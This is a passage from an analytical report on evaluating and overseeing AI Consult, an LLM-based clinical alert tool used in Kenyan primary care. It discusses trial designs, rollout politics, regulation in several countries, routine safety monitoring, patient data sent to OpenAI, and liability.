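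Penda's shadow mode already lets the tool check real visits without showing clinicians the results. PATH has planned a similar trial of LLMs in Rwanda, in which community health workers never see the models' answers. In PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, Bilal Mateen says using generative AI in such high-risk settings "requires deliberate progress".

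If physicians rate 400 red alerts and find that 4% are unsafe or inappropriate, as at Penda, the true share is probably between about 2.5% and 6.5%. Rating that many alerts would cost about $3,700 at the rate paid in Rwanda. The physicians should also record whether the clinic could have followed the advice that day, and review some visits with only green check marks to look for problems the tool missed.

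The ethical problem with silent running is that a correct warning about a dying patient could stay hidden and be discovered only later. A physician could review the most serious hidden alerts each day and phone the clinic when necessary. This would slightly weaken the comparison, but I think it would be worth it.

In a supervised pilot, a few clinics switch the alerts on, with a senior clinician available to review difficult cases. The pilot should measure how long visits take, how many red alerts remain unresolved and what happens when the connection fails. Clinicians also need a clear sign when the tool is offline. A six-month pilot would be safer than a three-month one, given how long Penda's staff took to get used to the tool.

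**Controlled rollout.** Many clinics take part in the last stage, which is the only one that can show whether patients benefit.

### How a stepped rollout could supply the missing outcome data

A ministry can't train every clinic at once, so some will start before others. If it chooses the order at random, in what researchers call a stepped-wedge trial, the clinics still waiting serve as a fair comparison group. Letting the keenest clinics go first would make it impossible to tell whether their patients did better because of the tool or because the clinics were already better.

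In this example, the clinics form four equal groups and a new group starts every three months:

| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | without | with | with | with | with |
| Group B | without | without | with | with | with |
| Group C | without | without | without | with | with |
| Group D | without | without | without | without | with |

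Researchers compare each clinic before and after it starts using the tool, and use the clinics still waiting for it to account for changes that affect every clinic, such as a malaria season. This design also solves two problems from the 2026 trial. Whole clinics switch together, so clinicians with the tool can't pass on what they learn from it to a comparison group in the same clinic. No clinic gives the tool up, so clinicians' memory of it can't affect a later period without it.

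The design needs many clinics. For this schedule, a standard approximation for the smallest fall in treatment failure that the study could reliably detect is:

smallest fall ≈ 2.8 × √[(8/3) × p(1 − p) ÷ (c × m)]

Here p is the average rate of treatment failure, c is the number of clinics and m is the number of patients whom researchers reach at each clinic in each three-month period. The 2.8 is 1.96 plus 0.84, as in the earlier calculation of trial size, and the 8/3 comes from having four groups and five periods. With 80 clinics, 200 patients per clinic per period and a failure rate of about 1.75%, the smallest detectable fall is 4.7 per 1,000 patients. That is just enough to detect a fall of 5 per 1,000, the trial's best estimate.

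Such a study would follow 80,000 patients, about twice as many as a trial that randomized clinicians. The extra patients are needed because every clinic would have the tool by the end. To detect 2 fewer failures per 1,000, researchers would need about 490,000 patients. Phoning that many would be very expensive, so they would have to use clinic and hospital records, which miss people who seek care elsewhere or die at home.

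The formula assumes that the lasting differences between clinics stay the same for 15 months. In practice some clinics will lose their best clinicians or run out of medicines, so a real study should have more than 80 clinics. Researchers should also decide in advance how to handle data from each clinic's first month, when the staff are still learning. If the model changes partway through, they need to record the date, because the result will then reflect both models.

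Politics may be the biggest threat to the design. After six months of good publicity, a minister may want the remaining clinics to start using the tool immediately. That would end the comparison early, so the ministry should commit publicly to the schedule before the first clinic starts.

### Caution or speed

Nicholas Okumu, an orthopaedic surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, wrote *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* for the development news outlet Devex in March 2026. Okumu (2026) warns that the greatest danger in any revolution is "a premature celebration", when the announcement comes before the evidence is complete. He contrasts the excitement that followed the 2025 error study with the different results of a second study of the same tool. Judging by the date, the second study was the record review, published nine days before his article.

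The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two studies examined different versions of AI Consult and addressed different questions. But the 2026 trial, published three months later, strengthened Okumu's argument. It had been too early to treat the fall in errors as proof that patients would do better. Okumu works on AI projects for health care himself and believes that AI could help close the gap in care if people deploy it thoughtfully.

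Bill Gates, who chairs the foundation that paid for the trial, argued against delay at a meeting in Rwanda in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026), he called for African countries to use AI from the early stages of its development, and warned that global health inequalities would deepen if they got it only after richer countries had benefited. Mateen points out that Africa has about a quarter of the world's disease burden and 3% of its health workers.

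Waiting for certainty could harm patients if the tool works. In a country with 50 million primary care visits a year, 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients would mean 250,000 fewer a year, though most of them would be minor. The trial's range also includes 1 more failure per 1,000, which would mean 50,000 extra a year, but the central estimate favours going ahead.

Gates's argument, though, is about which countries should go first, not how much evidence they need. A stepped rollout in African clinics would not make them wait for richer countries. In the schedule above, the average clinic would start seven and a half months later than if all clinics started on the first day, and some of that delay would happen anyway while staff trained. I think finding out whether the tool works justifies this short delay.

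### Programmes already under way

Several large programmes are already bringing AI tools to health workers and patients in Africa, but none seems to have announced that it will use AI Consult.

In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that efficiencies from AI could not make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. Those cuts threaten the medicines and staff needed to act on AI Consult's advice.

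Other programmes use different tools. *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Gates Foundation and the telecoms company MTN are spending $25 million over four years on a platform in Nigeria, which they hope will reach 500,000 women by 2030. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* describes a telephone service that lets rural health workers consult an LLM without an internet connection. A hotline like this could reach clinics that can't run AI Consult, but health workers would have to decide to call, which was the weakness of version 1 of AI Consult.

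Kenya itself seems to be at an early stage. On 21 November 2026, the Ministry of Health's *PS Oluga Explores Opportunities for AI in Healthcare Delivery* reported on a meeting about possible uses of AI, including improving clinical decisions.

Horizon1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI launched in January 2026, is the closest thing to a worldwide rollout of this kind of clinical AI. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, reports that it will begin in Rwanda and aims to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and surrounding communities by 2028. In July, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still listed it first among the foundation's projects in the country.

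Horizon1000's planned tools cover patient intake, triage, follow-up, referrals and medical information in local languages, according to GeekWire. Xtalks also lists help with following treatment guidelines and with paperwork. The help with guidelines resembles AI Consult, and OpenAI is involved in both projects, so Horizon1000 may borrow from Penda's work. But even if Horizon1000 succeeds, its results will be weak evidence for AI Consult unless it uses the same kind of automatic check.

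The $50 million budget comes to $50,000 per clinic, including technology and technical support. If a clinic with paper records spent all of its share on AI Consult, the money would last over three and a half years, based on the earlier estimate of $1,152 a month plus four cents a visit.

Horizon1000's backers say they will judge progress by whether the tools meaningfully improve patients' care and health workers' daily work. They have enough clinics to test this. If 1,000 clinics started using the tools in random order on the schedule above, researchers would need to reach about 16 patients per clinic every three months to detect 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000, and about 100 per clinic to detect 2 fewer.

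## Who monitors the tool in routine use

During the 2026 trial, several groups outside Penda looked for signs of harm, but most of their work ended with the trial. After a rollout, the organisation running AI Consult would do most of the monitoring itself, unless a regulator or buyer required more. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the version used in the trial was outside its remit. The board's new rules on medical software would probably cover a tool like this, but press reports disagree about whether the rules are final.

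### Safeguards that end with the trial

An independent safety board reviewed the trial at scheduled points, including after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending or ending it. Research assistants who did not work for Penda asked about possible harms when they phoned patients. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the researchers had to report each serious event to the sponsor, the ethics committees and the safety board within 48 hours of learning of it, and send a detailed report within five working days. The outside physicians then decided whether the tool had caused the event, without influence from Penda's internal reviews.

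After a rollout, somebody other than the Gates Foundation would have to pay for each safeguard:

| Safeguard in the trial | What would remain by default | Who could pay for more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety board | Nothing | A health ministry or regulator |
| Phone calls to every patient | Complaints and return visits | The clinic network, for a sample of patients |
| Serious events reported within 48 hours | Whatever the law or the clinic's policy requires | The clinic network or the tool's developer |
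| Outside physicians who judge the cause | The network's own quality team, if it has one | The buyer, as part of the contract |

Losing the phone calls may matter most. The trial recorded 3.4 serious adverse events per 1,000 patients. In the 2025 error study, staff filed only 0.3 patient safety reports per 1,000 visits. These figures count different things, since a hospitalization is a serious event even if the clinic did nothing wrong. But a more than tenfold gap suggests that a network relying on staff reports would miss many problems. Penda could phone a random 2% of its patients, about 20 people a day.

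### The settings error in the trial

A wrong setting in the EMR briefly gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before the researchers corrected it. They do not describe how they found the error.

A physician checking the quality of the advice would not have noticed this fault, because the advice was fine. To find it, somebody has to compare the list of people who have access with the list of people who should have it. In routine use, the same kind of mistake could switch the tool off for a whole clinic, or connect it to an untested prompt or model.

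A silent failure is more dangerous than unwanted access, because clinicians may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Something like this happened early in the error study, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Simple monitoring software can catch most such failures. A visit normally produces seven or eight checks, so a finished visit with no answers from the tool should prompt a call to the clinic. Each day, the software can also compare the model name, the prompt version and the list of users with an approved record.

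### Kenya's new rules on medical software

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the board decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Because of that decision, the trial did not need approval from the medical device regulator, only from an ethics committee, two counties and Kenya's science commission.

The Star (2026) reported in April that the board had published a guideline on medical device software. But *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) described it as a draft the same month, and *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) said in May that the board was still drafting the rules. According to Ngugi, the rules cover standalone software, including AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions. That describes AI Consult well, so Penda should ask the board for a new decision.

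Under these rules, developers would have to show that their software is safe, track its versions, monitor it after approval and report to the board every year. The clinical evidence must show that the software's output is medically meaningful, and according to Ouma, it can come from published literature, comparable products or new studies. AI Consult might meet that requirement with the evidence it already has, so approval would not mean that patients do better with the tool.

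Two other requirements could be much harder to meet. Paulyne Wairimu, who leads the board's work on medical devices, told The Star that developers must show that they will keep their data in Kenya and not share it with third parties. AI Consult sends clinicians' notes to OpenAI. Wairimu also said that AI tools need training on data from Kenyans, but Penda did not train GPT-4o and can't show what OpenAI trained it on. Read literally, these requirements would rule out the current design. The board may make exceptions for de-identified notes or general-purpose models, and Penda needs to know before it spends money on an application.

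### How other regulators would classify it

Rwanda's rules matter soonest, because Horizon1000 plans to start there. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025) took effect in December 2025. They sort software into four categories, with IV the highest, by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software contributes to the decision:

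| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the decision | Software informs the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Software for several conditions goes into the highest category that applies. AI Consult checks every kind of visit, including those of critically ill patients, so the top row applies. Category III seems likelier than category II. In the guidelines' examples, software that helps diagnose a life-threatening disease counts as driving the decision, and a red alert recommending oxygen for a baby looks more like that. Penda could argue that the tool only informs clinicians, which would put it in category II.

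If the tool were in category III, the developer would have to send Rwanda FDA a report on its stability every three months and check just as often whether its advice is worse for some groups of patients. The developer would also have to report serious adverse events within 10 days. Kenya's guideline draws on the same International Medical Device Regulators Forum framework, so its categories may turn out similar.

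India has a different system of four classes, A to D. The *Guidance Document on Medical Device Software* (2026) from CDSCO, the country's drug and device regulator, excludes record systems that only manage patients' data but covers AI software with a medical purpose. Penda's EMR might therefore be exempt while AI Consult was not. Manufacturers must explain how any off-the-shelf software in a product affects safety, which would presumably apply to GPT-4o. The National Law Review's *From Code to Compliance* (2026) adds that they must watch for hallucinations and declining performance after launch, and may have to test foreign-trained models on Indian patients.

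South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, published *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* in September 2025, before it had begun registering any medical devices. In the document, SAHPRA thanks PATH, the trial's sponsor, for technical advice. Regulators with few AI specialists need outside help, but they should also seek it from people who are not promoting such products.

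Kenya's original decision was not unusual. According to guidance from the US regulator, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device.

The World Health Organization (WHO) can advise governments but can't approve or ban a tool. Its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, a category that includes GPT-4o, recommends that governments require independent audits of these models after release if they are used on a large scale, and that the results be public. No independent body is responsible for auditing AI Consult in Kenya.

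### Why approval is not enough

Nicholas Okumu, the Nairobi surgeon who urged caution after the early studies, told NPR that "even AI that's approved can still cause harm, so oversight has to stay active." Agweyu and colleagues support this view in the record review, where they compare the monitoring that AI tools need with pharmacovigilance, the search for side effects after a drug goes on sale. They also ask why developers would accept this extra burden if no regulator required it.

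Comparing AI Consult to a drug is useful, but the two differ in important ways. The clinic can't rely on patients to report the tool's mistakes as they might report a rash from a new pill, because a patient who gets the wrong medicine has never seen the screen and may not know the tool exists. Penda does have a log of every alert, whereas nobody records every time a drug affects a patient. This makes AI Consult easier to monitor, provided somebody reads the log.

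### A minimum monitoring scheme

The scheme below uses measures that Penda already collects or could add without much new software. The thresholds are starting points, and a health system should adjust them after its pilot.

| What to monitor | How often | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or slow answers; changes to the model, prompt or users | Continuously | No answers from a clinic for 30 minutes while it is seeing patients, or any unapproved change | Tell clinicians that the tool is off, or restore the approved settings |
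| Share of visits with a red alert, and share with one unresolved | Weekly, by clinic | A rise or fall of more than a quarter | Review extra alerts from that clinic |
| Physicians' ratings of 200 red alerts | Monthly, and after every change | 13 or more unsafe or inappropriate | Undo any recent change and review 200 more |
| Physicians' review of 100 visits with only green check marks | Monthly | A missed problem that could have caused serious harm | Test whether the tool misses it in similar cases |
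| Incident reports and calls to a sample of patients | Serious events within 48 hours | A death or serious injury to which the advice probably contributed | Switch off that type of advice, or the whole tool, until outside physicians have investigated |

One named clinician, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should be able to switch the tool off without asking the vendor or management. That clinician should not hold stock options in the company or have the job of increasing use of the tool.

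Switching off AI Consult could also harm patients. If the tool prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the trial's best estimate, a week without it at Penda would mean about 38 more failures. A suspicious count should therefore lead to more reviews, while strong evidence of serious harm justifies an immediate shutdown. Since nobody has shown that the tool benefits patients, the person in charge should not hesitate for long over whether to shut it down.

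### How many alerts physicians must review

In the trial, about 4% of red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. Suppose a change to the prompt doubles this to 8%. If physicians review n alerts and the true share of bad ones is p, the probability of finding at least k bad ones is:

P(at least k) = the sum, for i from k to n, of [n! ÷ (i! × (n − i)!)] × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The health system chooses k so that it rarely investigates when nothing has changed. The table gives the results for three sample sizes. Costs are based on $9.17 per review, the rate paid in the Rwandan study.

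| Red alerts reviewed | Investigate if at least this many are bad | Chance of a false alarm at 4% | Chance of noticing a rise to 8% | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 37% | $459 |
| 100 | 8 | 5% | 55% | $917 |
| 200 | 13 | 6% | 82% | $1,834 |

The health system would probably miss the change with 50 reviews a month but would have a good chance of noticing it with 200. At 200, it would investigate a false alarm about once every 17 months. About 35% of visits with the tool begin with a red alert, so physicians would have to open about 570 visits at random to find 200 with a red alert at the start, and selecting them from the log is quicker.

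At Penda, 200 reviews a month would add 5.5 cents to the cost of each visit. At a single clinic with 1,600 visits a month, the same number of reviews would add $1.15 per visit, so small clinics would have to share one set of reviews. Because a combined sample can hide a fault that affects only one clinic, the scheme also tracks alert rates by clinic.

Monthly reviews are too slow after a change. If the share of bad red alerts doubled, Penda's clinicians would see about 15 more bad alerts a day, or 450 in a month. Penda produces enough red alerts in a day to draw a sample of 200, so physicians could finish the review that week.

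The reviewers' standards can change too. If a stricter physician joins the panel, the lower ratings could look like a fault in the tool. Physicians should also re-rate some old alerts each month without knowing which ones are old. If the ratings of those alerts fall as well, the reviewers' standards have probably changed.

### What OpenAI receives

AI Consult runs seven or eight checks per visit, so Penda sends OpenAI about three million requests a year. Each request contains a patient's notes without the name or other direct identifiers.

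Removing identifiers makes a patient harder, but not impossible, to recognise. Clinicians type free text, and a note might mention that the patient teaches at a particular school or is married to a local politician. A rare disease combined with an age and a date can also identify someone. The trial paper does not describe how the software finds such details in free text. Penda could have staff search a few hundred outgoing messages for anything that would let a neighbour recognise the patient.

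Agweyu and colleagues state that the trial complied with Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019. The Act treats health information as sensitive and requires the patient's consent and appropriate safeguards before anyone processes it outside Kenya. The Act doesn't apply to information that can no longer identify anyone, so whether these requirements apply depends on how well the de-identification works.

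In the trial, patients gave written consent after learning that their clinician might use an AI tool, but routine care has no such step. Penda lets patients opt out of research on their records, which is different from refusing to have their notes sent to OpenAI. A clinic could explain the tool when patients register, name the company that receives the notes, and let the clinician turn the checks off for anyone who objects. It might be that few patients would refuse, since only 3% of the people eligible for the trial declined to take part, although some who agreed to a study might not agree to permanent use.

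### Who is responsible for a mistake

Clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients' care during the trial. This arrangement is simple, but it means they can be blamed for following a bad alert or for rejecting a good one.

The log makes rejecting an alert look especially bad, because it can show that a clinician acknowledged a red alert and carried on without showing that they had a good reason. Clinicians who fear being blamed may follow every red alert, even the bad ones. A short box for the clinician's reason would help, as would a written promise not to punish reasonable refusals.

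The clinic network should share responsibility, because it chooses the tool, writes the prompt and may press clinicians to clear their alerts. It is less clear how a court would divide the blame among the network, the EMR's vendor and OpenAI, and the answer will differ between countries. Regulators place most duties on the "manufacturer", but three companies made AI Consult. Penda is the natural choice for that role because it decided what the alerts should cover. Another health system that rewrote the prompt might become the manufacturer of its own version, perhaps without realising it. Contracts should settle who reports incidents, who pays for an investigation and who compensates a patient after a software fault.

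### Whether strict rules would delay a useful tool

Heavy requirements could do harm where doctors are scarce. The Star warns that smaller companies in Kenya may face higher costs and longer waits. In Rwanda, a new application can take nine months, not counting the developer's preparation time. If AI Consult works, patients go without its benefit for that long. A company that can't afford the paperwork may never apply.

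Some rules could make the tool less safe. Rwanda FDA requires approval before a developer changes the clinical algorithm or how users interpret its output. Penda changed its prompt several times in the first weeks to remove bad alerts, and a similar fix in Rwanda might have to wait for approval. Replacing GPT-4o would almost certainly count as a major change. If that review also took nine months, OpenAI's three months' notice would run out long before the new model was approved. The definition of an adverse event is also broad and includes incorrect output that misguides a clinical decision. At Penda's scale, with about 15 bad red alerts a day, a developer might have to file several reports daily even if no patient came to harm.

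But a lack of rules also causes delay. Agweyu and colleagues complain in the record review that uncertainty about which AI tools count as medical devices makes it risky to develop them for wide use. A small company could plan more easily for a short list of clear duties than for a regulator that might change its mind.

Regulators can also avoid repeating each other's work. Rwanda FDA offers a shorter review for software that WHO or a recognised foreign regulator has already approved, if the design and intended use are the same. India's guidance allows for an "algorithm change protocol", in which the developer and regulator agree in advance which updates the developer may make and how it must test them. Under such a protocol, Penda could correct a wrong oxygen cut-off the same day, but would still need permission to let the tool prescribe.
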